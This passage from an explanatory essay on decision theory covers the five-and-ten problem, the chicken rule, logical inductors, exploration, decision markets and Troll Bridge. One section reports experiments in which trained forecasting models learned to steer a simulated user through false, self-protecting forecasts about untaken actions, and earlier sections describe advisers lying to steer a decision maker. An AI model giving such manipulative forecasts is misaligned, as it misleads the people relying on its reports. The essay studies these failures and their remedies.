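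The symbol ∞ stands for something greater than any number. No bill pays ∞, so PA can prove "if I take this bill, I get ∞" only by proving that the agent won't take that bill. If PA did prove this, the agent would record ∞ and then take a bill with ∞ beside it, which PA had proved it wouldn't take. This never happens if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The test for ∞ therefore fails for both bills, and the agent goes on to record 5 and 10. If there is a largest possible payoff, starting each list with that payoff works just as well.

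### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a more direct remedy, which Slepnev described in the 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

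In the original derivation, a proof that the $10 pays 0 led the agent to take the $5, but under the chicken rule it would lead the agent to take the $10. PA can also prove that the $10 pays 10, and together these results imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, which triggers the rule. The spurious proof would no longer make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem no longer implies that one exists. As long as PA is sound, the rule is never triggered.

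A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* wondered whether an agent could ever decide anything if it does the opposite of whatever it is sure it will do. It can, because it decides by comparing payoffs, though it never has a proof of its decision before making it.

Starting every list with ∞ builds the same threat into the comparison, since a proof that the agent won't take an action would push that action to the top of the ranking. Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, this is the only search order that guarantees the best payoff when the designer knows the available actions and the possible payoffs, but not which action has which payoff. If the designer starts any list with a lower figure, some possible payoff is higher than the lowest starting figure. If another action has that payoff, the agent will never take the action whose list starts lowest, whatever its payoff.

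The result is narrower than the paper's heading "Playing chicken is the only way to win" suggests. Other search orders do well in particular universes, as the lists starting with 9 and 7 do for the two bills. The proof also does not cover satisficers or other agents outside the model.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also doesn't know whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The loss of self-knowledge is limited, because an observer who trusts PA can work out that the agent takes the $10, but the agent can't prove this in PA and so can't use it as a premise in its other plans. The agent that scores actions by their highest provable payoff has the same limitation. Benson-Tilsen sees his theorem as slight evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs can't avoid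 this sort of handicap, and as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, that a spurious proof can get around the rule by using an event that always accompanies the action. Suppose an agent pictures the number on a bill just before choosing it, and only then. Using scans of the agent's brain, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving which bill it takes. If it took the $10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts what we proved, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the mental image. In both cases, the agent can prove a spurious claim about the $10 without first proving that it won't take that bill.

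This objection doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If assuming that the agent takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, then PA proves that it doesn't take the $10, and the oracle confirms this whether or not anyone has written out the proof. The objection does apply to an agent that reacts only to proofs it has already found. Even then, a designer could answer it by letting the check for untaken actions run slightly longer than the search for payoffs, because the same contradiction yields both the proof about the payoff and the proof that the action isn't taken.

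The post's author also calls the rule a hack, because it prevents one kind of contradiction without providing a way to construct counterfactuals. This criticism seems right, since the rule rules out certain proofs but the agent still has only material conditionals to reason with.

The chicken rule has drawbacks in other problems too. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), agents that go along with proofs about their own actions are vulnerable to spurious proofs, while agents willing to defy them can fail in Troll Bridge. For agents that use probabilities, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule.

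### Putting another program in the agent's place

In some remedies, the agent works out what would happen if a program that simply takes the $10 were in its place, rather than what follows if the agent itself takes the $10. That program does take the $10, so the agent isn't reasoning from a false premise. The program also doesn't search for proofs, so there is no self-reference for Löb's theorem to apply to.

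The version in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* keeps more of the original agent. The agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate taking the $10 at decision 12, it imagines a copy of itself that takes the $10 at that decision without deliberating but is otherwise identical. It does the same for the $5, then takes the action of whichever copy it can prove does best. One commenter observes that this solves the problem by restoring a barrier between the decision process and everything else, which makes the action an input again, as it is for a person playing a video game.

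This is all the agent needs to choose between two bills on a table. Benson-Tilsen notes that if the payoff depends only on the action, an agent could evaluate its options correctly by considering other programs in its place. He keeps the more troublesome conditionals because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

The main difficulty with this remedy is how it handles copies of the agent. Putting a different program in the agent's place is essentially causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes and holds everything else fixed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent considers cooperating by putting a cooperating program in its own place while the copy's action stays the same. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and each receives 1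 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. A proof-search agent can prove that the copy returns the same output as it does, and therefore that it gets 2 if it cooperates.

The agent could also replace the copy in its imagined scenario. But it would have to find everything in the world that computes the same decision, including programs written in another language. An agent that could do this would already know how the world depends on its choice, which is what it needed counterfactuals to work out.

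Another problem is that an opponent that reads source code might cooperate with the agent but defect against a program that cooperates unconditionally. If the agent imagines the unconditional program in its place, it learns how that program would do, not how it would do itself.

The discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* includes a stranger example, in which a demon looks for violations of the laws of physics and would destroy the universe if it found one. The demon should make no difference to anyone's decisions, because it will never find a violation. But an agent using causal decision theory evaluates an action it doesn't take by imagining a physically impossible event, and in that scenario the demon would destroy the universe. The agent would therefore avoid the $10 for a reason very like a spurious proof.

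### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Counterfactual nonrealism avoids reasoning about logical impossibilities by denying that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it chooses, an agent doesn't know what it will do, and it can use material conditionals to work out what each action guarantees. Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about the other actions are vacuously true.

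This is close to how proof-search agents already work, so it doesn't solve their problem. An agent that becomes certain of its action too early can still derive a spurious claim about the alternative and act on it. It probably needs the chicken rule to prevent this.

Another approach treats an agent's source code as something that depends on its choices. Suppose a robot reads its own code, A, and works out that A takes the $5. If the robot had taken the $10, its code would have had to be something else, B, and it would have read B instead. To evaluate the $10, the robot imagines a consistent world in which it has code B and receives $10. The proof that A takes the $5 doesn't contradict this world, because the robot never supposes that A takes the $10. The robot also doesn't need the chicken rule.

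However, a world in which the robot has different code might also differ in other ways. Suppose the robot has repeatedly chosen between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. A program that went right after all that experience would be unusual, and the worlds that tend to produce unusual programs might also have unusual payoffs. If a tenth of those worlds pay extremely well, the robot may decide to act like a program that goes right about one time in ten, in the hope of being in one of them. It would keep doing this no matter how often it had seen left pay more. This argument relies on loose guesses about which worlds produce which programs. If it is correct, the robot would lose money because it overvalues the worse option, which is a different failure from the five-and-ten problem.

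Logical counterfactuals, the alternative to this approach, seem even odder. They require us to suppose that a program built to get the most money chooses the smaller amount with its code unchanged. It is more natural to infer from such a choice that the robot wasn't a pure maximizer. But the approach is still a sketch without an exact decision procedure, so it's hard to tell how serious the objection is.

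### Beliefs that don't obey Löb's theorem

The derivation of the five-and-ten problem needs Löb's theorem, so another possible remedy is to use a logic in which the theorem fails. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines this for logics of belief, in which □P means "the agent believes P" instead of "P is provable". Löb's theorem then holds for an agent that can form self-referential sentences and has three further features:

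- it believes everything that the logic proves
- it believes whatever follows from its beliefs by simple "if-then" steps
- whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it, which logicians call positive introspection.

The usual logics of belief have these features and also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that these assumptions conflict if the agent can form self-referential sentences. Because the agent never believes a contradiction, the statement "if I believe a contradiction, it is true" is vacuously true, and the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem, the agent must then believe the contradiction.

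Ahrenbach's solution is to drop positive introspection. An agent that thinks believing P would make P true is then not forced to believe P. For example, the people in the town with the bakery can accept that the rumour would come true if everyone believed it, and still not believe it.

Ahrenbach does not discuss the five-and-ten problem, and his logics would solve only part of it. An agent that used them would no longer be bound to conclude that it takes the $5, but it might still come to believe this for another reason, such as a reliable predictor telling it so. It could then infer that taking the $10 pays nothing, since that step needs only the material conditional.

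An agent that relies on PA proofs also cannot use this remedy. PA can verify its own proofs, so the counterpart of positive introspection is a theorem of PA, and a designer cannot remove it. An agent that can use Ahrenbach's logics again loses some self-knowledge, because it may believe something without believing that it does. It might also lose some useful behaviour. Critch's FairBot relies on a version of Löb's theorem to cooperate with its copy, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with his logics would cooperate.

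### Is the logical "if" to blame?

Chris Leong, who commented on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* and blames the logical "if" for the problem, thinks the problem is so easy to avoid that avoiding it is little evidence for a theory of counterfactuals. Leong would prefer philosophical arguments for the theory.

The remedies partly support this diagnosis. An agent that considers a different program in its place stops using the logical "if" in the harmful way and takes the $10. But satisficers and agents that start their lists with ∞ still use the logical "if", and they also take the $10. The logical "if" does harm when the agent's method of ranking options also lets vacuous claims make an option look worse.

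A reply in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the problem isn't specific to any formalization or algorithm. An agent that takes the $10 may first consider a world in which its reasoning led it to take the $5. The commenter sees the core of the problem as what that reasoning could be, and what the agent in the $10 world should conclude from it. The chicken rule doesn't answer this, since it only stops the agent from proving which world it is in. Imagining another program that takes the $5 doesn't answer it either, since that program does so without any reasoning. If the commenter is right, a spurious proof is one bad answer to a question that other kinds of agent also face. The wiki entry *5-and-10* says more cautiously that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it may deduce about itself.

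The linear logic post's author gave Leong an example that doesn't use the logical "if". Suppose an agent evaluates each action by its conditional expectation, the expected payoff given that it takes the action. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, so its conditional expectation is undefined. Leong replied that the problem was apparently broader than he had realised, but he still thought it was hard only for particular systems that are vulnerable to it.

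## Agents that condition on their own actions: logical inductors and decision markets

An agent can compare the two bills without using proofs or the logical "if", by working out a conditional expectation for each bill and taking the one with the higher figure. Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about the world. The probabilities behind each figure come from a ratio:

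$$P(\text{payoff} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{payoff and action})}{P(\text{action})}.$$

Suppose an agent assigns 80% probability to taking the $5 and receiving $5, and 20% to taking the $10 and receiving $10. Given that it takes the $10, its probability of receiving $10 is 0.2/0.2, or 1. The 80% chance that it takes the $5 does not affect this result. With material conditionals, any claim of the form "if I take the $10, I get X" would be at least 80% likely, because it is true whenever the agent takes the $5. Conditional probability therefore looks like a good replacement for the material conditional, but it depends on the agent giving each action a nonzero probability.

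### When the agent is sure what it will do

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the ratio for the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this certainty is hard to avoid in the standard theory. A Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it also knows what it will do. An agent with less computing power might not work out every logical truth, but it could still work out its own action.

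An undefined value doesn't favour either bill, so the agent's choice depends on how the programmer handled the error. If the program replaces the undefined value with 0, an agent that is sure it will take the $5 rates the $10 at 0, and therefore takes the $5.

The usual reply is that no real machine should be completely certain of its actions, since its hardware might fail. Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) why this doesn't help much. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent expects to be damaged and to pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

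Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the $10, and that it would never take the $10 otherwise. If the damage from the ray would cost it $1,000, its conditional expectation for the $10 is $10 − $1,000, or −$990, so it takes the $5. Making the accident rarer doesn't change this figure, because the probability of the accident cancels out when the conditional expectation is calculated. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined probabilities are not the main problem. Conditional probabilities also reflect whatever would cause the agent to take an action, which may be irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

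The agent's estimate of the value of taking the $10 depends on a prediction of its own behaviour, and it is too low. Experience won't correct the estimate, because the agent rarely takes the $10, and when it does, its circuits really are damaged. If the agent had instead started out almost certain of taking the $10, it would have associated the $5 with cosmic rays and gone on taking the $10.

### Whether a deliberating agent should predict itself

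Some philosophers would say that the agent's first mistake was to assign a probability to its own choice. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this position, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. This would prevent the division by zero but still allow the one-in-a-billion chance of a cosmic ray. The strong thesis is that the agent gives its options no probabilities at all.

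In the arguments for the strong thesis, a probability is a betting rate. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for $9, a bet that pays $20 if it rains, its probability of rain is 9/20. Spohn argues that this method fails for bets on one's own actions. Suppose someone who is choosing between the two bills can bet that she will take the $5. If the bet costs $12 and pays $18, she should accept it and take the $5, since she ends up with $11 instead of $10. If it costs $4 and pays $6, she should decline, because accepting it and taking the $5 would leave her with only $7. The ratio of price to payout is two-thirds in both cases. Her decision depends on how much she stands to gain, not on the ratio, so no ratio measures her probability of taking the $5.

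Levi considers an agent choosing between $5 and $10 who can pay $3 for a bet that returns $3 if she takes the $10. She loses nothing by buying the bet and then taking the $10, so Levi infers that her betting rate for taking the $10 is 1, which leaves 0 for the $5. He also holds that an action isn't a real option for someone who is certain she won't do it. Together, these claims would mean that only rational actions are options, and a theory of rational choice could never advise anyone against anything. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the agent has probabilities for the two actions.

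Rabinowicz finds both arguments unconvincing. He reads Spohn as assuming that the agent is certain to act rationally after accepting the bet, which conflicts even with the weak thesis. Levi shows that the agent would accept the bet together with the $10, but not that she would accept the bet on its own. If she has any doubt about taking the $10, she could lose $3 with no prospect of a gain. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who would change lanes and accelerate but wouldn't accelerate if he might not change lanes.

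James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), argues that probabilities for one's own acts are coherent, though hard to measure with bets. He thinks they do no harm as long as an act's probability isn't used to calculate its value. Alan Hájek also rebuts the main arguments for the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), and Arif Ahmed criticizes it too. Levi answered Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objecting that even the weak thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, is too strong to be true.

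Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is about words. Joyce counts a person's growing intention to act as a kind of belief about what she will do, while Levi's side does not. Both sides accept something close to what Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis, that people who are still deciding may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do.

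An agent that followed this principle would avoid the cosmic-ray mistake, because it wouldn't treat its usual preference for the $5 as a reason to associate taking the $10 with damage. But it would still need a conditional expectation for taking the $10. Frank Ramsey thought that someone could have a degree of belief in a result given an action without having one in the action itself. Defining conditional beliefs this way avoids the 0/0, but the agent could still expect $0 from taking the $10.

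Designers might also find it hard to keep these probabilities out of an agent. Rabinowicz shows that an agent with conditional probabilities in both directions can usually calculate the unconditional ones. Suppose the agent knows how likely an observer is to predict each action when the agent takes it, and how likely the agent is to take each action when the observer predicts it. It can then calculate its probability of taking the $10 by solving two equations.

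### The trader that never loses

In a logical inductor's market, programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true. The price of a contract is the inductor's probability for the statement. Traders that bet well become richer and gain more influence over prices.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant applies such a market to an endless series of five-and-ten problems. In each round, an agent uses the market prices to calculate its expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. Its actual payoff is the value of the bill it takes. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors the agent keeps taking the $5, even though it should learn to take the $10 after so many rounds.

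The failure comes from conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition isn't met. A trader can build one from two ordinary contracts. Suppose contract X pays $1 if the agent takes the $10 and receives $10, and contract Y pays $1 if the agent takes the $10. If X costs 1 cent and Y costs 4 cents, the market's probability of receiving $10 given that the agent takes the $10 is 25%. A trader that wants to bet that this is too high sells one X for 1 cent and spends the cent on a quarter of a Y.

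If the agent takes the $5, both contracts are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10 and receives $10, the trader owes $1 on X and collects 25 cents on Y, for a net loss of 75 cents. Selling X also pushes its price down, which lowers the agent's estimate of what it would get by taking the $10.

Garrabrant supposes that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. In every round, it spends all of it on conditional bets that hold the estimate for the $5 at 5 and the estimate for the $10 below that, say at 0. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The rich trader was right about the $5, and its bets about the $10 are cancelled, so it still has all its money for the next round. It can repeat the trick every round only if the market receives each result before the next round begins. Otherwise, it can use the trick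 only in rounds that are far enough apart.

A poorer trader that knew the true value of the $10 couldn't correct the price, because its own bets on the $10 would be cancelled too. It would never earn enough to outbid the rich trader.

Garrabrant regards spurious proofs as another form of the same problem. The rich trader's bets are safe only because the agent won't take the $10, and the agent won't take it because of those bets. As in the proof-based case, the value assigned to taking the $10 is too low, and the agent never sees evidence against it. But here the claim about the $10 is a wrong estimate rather than a vacuous truth, and it doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. The trader would lose money if the agent took the $10 even once.

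The failure also depends on which traders start with the money. Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the $5, so the example doesn't pass the inevitability test. One commenter explains that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often resort to worst cases like this one, where a hostile trader is rich enough to control the price. The commenter expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but calls that a difficult question.

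Two other comments suggest that the example is easier than it looks. One notes that an agent with a halting oracle handles the five-and-ten problem even without the chicken rule, and concludes that the problem arises because the logical inductor is a poor approximation to such an agent. The other suggests requiring the logical inductor's probabilities to respect simple logical relations and to equal 1 for anything already proved.

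The second suggestion works because the payoff rule in the example is simple. The market can quickly prove that if the agent takes the $10, it receives $10, so it must give probability 0 to the agent taking the $10 and receiving anything else. As long as taking the $10 has nonzero probability, the expected payoff conditional on taking it is exactly $10, and no trader can change that, however rich. But the same commenter says that logical inductors are meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. If the universe ran a long computation before paying out, the market would not have the proof in time, and the rich trader could again set the price.

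### Exploration and its costs

Garrabrant considers exploration as a remedy, where the agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε. Bets about taking the $10 are then sometimes settled. If ε is 1%, the rich trader loses money in about one round in 100 and eventually can't control the price. Garrabrant reports that the agent then learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. Exploration would also help the cosmic-ray agent, because its circuits would be undamaged most of the times it took the $10.

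The agent has to actually explore, not just believe that it might. A reader of Garrabrant's post proposed instead giving new traders enough money to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum, hoping that this would make the rich trader lose its wealth. But as a commenter replied, the rich trader's bets conditional on the agent taking the $10 would still be cancelled whenever the agent took the $5, so they could lose money only if the agent sometimes took the $10.

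The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, traders could offer one price for exploration rounds and another for ordinary rounds, and the ordinary price would never be tested. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. This is close to the chicken rule, but a high probability triggers it instead of a proof.

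Exploration is dangerous when some actions are very harmful. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually drive off a cliff if that is one of its options. If it explores in one decision out of 1,000, it has about a 63% chance of exploring at least once in its next 1,000 decisions.

A subtler problem is that exploration only shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. An agent that explores may find that theft pays well, since the interviewer can't foresee a random theft and may not think a one-off is worth punishing. The agent could then conclude that stealing is a good policy, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent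 with that policy.

Garrabrant describes a similar trap using the two bills. The agent still receives the value of the bill it takes, but it also receives a much larger reward that increases with the probability its own logical inductor assigns to its taking the $5. Suppose this reward is $100 times the probability, and the agent takes the bill it doesn't favour in one round out of 100.

| Usual choice | Reward from the prediction | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
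|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

The agent does better if it usually takes the $5, because it then receives $104 in most rounds instead of $11. But the prediction is already fixed when the agent explores, so it finds that taking the $10 earns $5 more, whichever bill it usually takes. It therefore ends up taking the $10 almost every time and misses the large reward.

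Exploration has a similar effect on an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent trying to imitate it. When the agent defects at random, the opponent can't predict this and cooperates, so the agent learns that defecting gets a better result. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection and defects as well. In both examples, the agent has tried every option many times but still undervalues one because its data come from unrepresentative situations.

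### Advisers and the option nobody takes

A person who relies on forecasts can have much the same problem as Garrabrant's agent. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the decision maker acts on the forecasts. The decision maker takes only one action, so the bets on the others are void.

The difficulty already appears with a single adviser. Suppose a decision maker must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill without seeing them, and pays an adviser to forecast what each is worth. The adviser receives a fixed fee minus the squared error, in dollars, of the forecast for the bill the decision maker takes. If the adviser forecasts $5 for the first bill and $0 for the second, the decision maker takes the first. The forecast for that bill is correct and the other is never checked, so the adviser gets the full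 fee. Honest forecasts of $5 and $10 would also earn the full fee, so the payment scheme gives the adviser no reason to prefer them.

The problem gets worse when the better option is risky, because the adviser then has a positive reason to lie about it. If the $10 bill is replaced with an envelope that is equally likely to contain $20 or nothing, an honest forecast of $10 will be wrong by $10 either way, and the adviser will receive a penalty of 100. By forecasting $0 for the envelope instead, the adviser can steer the decision maker to the predictable $5 and avoid any penalty.

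Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show the same thing happening in a market. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's true chance is only 1/3. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast for the option that the company chooses. If this trader reports honestly, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader lowers solar to 1/3 and falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9.

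Othman and Sandholm proved the first general result of this kind in 2010. They showed that if a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which she prefers, can guarantee that a single expert reports honestly on the best option. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to markets and found that strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some chance of being chosen. In their proof, two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both, and it can't be honest for both.

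If every action has a nonzero probability of being chosen, the decision maker can restore the adviser's incentive to be honest by dividing the score for the chosen action by the probability that she would choose it. Suppose she takes the option with the lower forecast 1% of the time. If the adviser forecasts $0 for the $10 bill, the penalty rises from 100 to 10,000 but applies only 1% of the time, so the expected penalty is 100, the same as if she checked the forecast every time. The table gives the adviser's expected penalty for both versions of the problem.

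| Forecasts | $10 bill, always takes the higher forecast | Envelope, always takes the higher forecast | $10 bill, random choice with weighted scores | Envelope, random choice with weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| $5 and $0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being chosen, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any.

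This remedy also relies on exploration and has some of the same drawbacks. The decision maker can make the chance of a bad choice as small as she likes, but she must be willing to follow through on that choice, and the smaller the chance, the larger the payments that go with it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) names construction projects and loans as decisions for which random choice is a serious obstacle. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used these weighted scores in simulations to train agents that pool their information to make decisions. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real-world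 decisions with decision markets as a hard problem in general.

Unlike an agent with a spurious proof, the adviser knows what the $10 is worth and lies about it, and only the decision maker is misled. Better incentives can stop the adviser from lying, but they can't help if the adviser sincerely believes that the $10 is worthless.

### Recommendations and competing advisers

A decision maker can avoid choosing at random by asking an adviser to recommend one action and forecast only that action's result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies this setup and shows that the decision maker should in effect give or sell the adviser shares in the outcome. An adviser with a 10% share gets $1 for recommending the $10 and 50 cents for recommending the $5, so it has an incentive to recommend honestly. It doesn't have to estimate the value of the bill the decision maker leaves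 behind. Fallenstein's satisficer is similarly safe because it relies only on a claim about the action it takes.

The decision maker can also learn how much the adviser expects the recommended action to bring in. She offers shares at a range of prices, and the adviser buys them until the price exceeds what the adviser thinks they are worth. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this expected value is the only information about the outcome that she can strictly incentivise the adviser to report honestly. If she also paid for accuracy about, say, the chance of a particular result, the adviser would start to favour actions with predictable results, as in the envelope example. With several advisers, she must also stop them from betting against the project, since they could then profit from its failure.

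Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that the decision maker would have to specify exactly how much she values each outcome, which is often difficult. Hudson's alternative keeps forecasts for every action but makes two or more advisers compete. Each adviser's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always sum to zero. In the simplest version, the decision maker is optimistic, meaning she believes the most favourable forecast she receives for each action.

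Suppose two advisers both know what the bills are worth, but the first forecasts $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill. If the second forecasts $5 and $10, the decision maker takes the $10 bill. The first adviser's forecast is wrong by $10 and the second's is exactly right, so the second gains 100 and the first loses 100. The false forecast can't last, because the other adviser gains by correcting it. Advisers also gain nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable option. When two honest advisers forecast $10 for the envelope, both have an expected penalty of 100, so the difference between their penalties is zero, as it would be for the $5 bill.

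Hudson proves that under these rules the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no adviser could gain by being the only one to change their forecasts. She doesn't have to choose at random. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. Advisers may still be somewhat wrong about actions she doesn't take, but not in a way that changes her choice.

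The main theorem assumes all the advisers know the true probabilities. If they all believed the $10 was worthless, none would expect to profit from saying otherwise. Optimism would help against Garrabrant's rich trader, though. If the agent acted on the highest estimate any trader offered for each bill, one poor trader with a correct estimate would make the agent take the $10, and the rich trader's bets would then lose money.

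Hudson also tested the idea on small trained models. In each decision, a simulated user chose among eight actions with eight possible outcomes, and a randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was. The models forecast the outcome of every action, and the user was more likely to take actions with good forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training account for how each forecast affected the user's choice, so the models could improve their scores by steering the user.

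Models trained without competition did this. They became very accurate about the actions that the user took, but their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The errors reinforced themselves because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to keep the user away from that action. Training also discouraged the model from correcting the forecast if a correction would make the user more likely to take the action. The user chose partly at random, so every action had some chance of being taken, but Hudson didn't weight the scores by those chances as Chen and colleagues require.

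Under zero-sum training, forecasts for all eight actions kept getting more accurate, and the user's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the user. Making two different forecasts from the same model compete against each other reduced the steering faster than removing the incentive to steer did. These experiments show that training that rewards steering can produce false, self-protecting forecasts about untaken actions. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where nobody deliberately rewards steering.

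## Troll Bridge: an agent with the chicken rule that refuses a safe crossing

The chicken rule and exploration both protect an agent by making it take some actions for reasons unrelated to the actions' value. Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem in which this protection harms the agent. Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge* (2019), and thinks the story about the troll came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

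An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a faulty reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The definition of a faulty reason depends on how the agent works. For an agent that relies on proofs in PA, the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea. Almost everyone believes PA is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. The agent still refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

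### The proof-search agent

The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove, the same kind of search that gets the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. It already knows that staying gives 0, so it only has to check whether it can prove that crossing gives 10. It has a halting oracle, as in Benson-Tilsen's model, so proof length doesn't matter.

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA proves a contradiction: return −10
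    if A() = cross:                               return 10
    otherwise:                                    return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    otherwise:                             return stay
```

This search has the chicken rule built in. If PA proved that the agent won't cross, it would also prove vacuously that crossing yields 10, so the agent would cross.

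Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. Crossing can't pay both 10 and −10, so PA also proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can verify that it has a proof that crossing pays 10, and the agent's code shows that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent does cross.
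4. PA has now proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves C, C is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing pays 10, and the agent stays.

Demski's own version first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter correctly objected that the theorem can't be used this way in general. The argument above avoids this problem by first supposing that PA proves C.

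Another objection, from Stuart Armstrong, is that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. If the agent crossed by default, step 2 would fail. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. The troll could also be changed to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. Demski expected the proof to work for this troll too, but hadn't checked it in detail.

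Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying, not to the decision itself. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

The problem in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* has the same structure without the troll. The post says the mistake is inferring "its proof search succeeded" from "the agent took this action", which reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but it is a poor way to work out what an action would lead to. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, the usual remedy is to cut the links between an action and its causes, so that supposing the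 action changes only what comes after it. The post says that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent.

### Where the agent's logic keeps the other action

Fallenstein had earlier constructed a similar problem that helps explain why the chicken rule goes wrong. Action 2 always leads to a middling outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. If PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, then it won't, so a program that takes action 1 without searching for proofs gets the best outcome. But a proof-search agent that tests the best outcomes first takes action 2.

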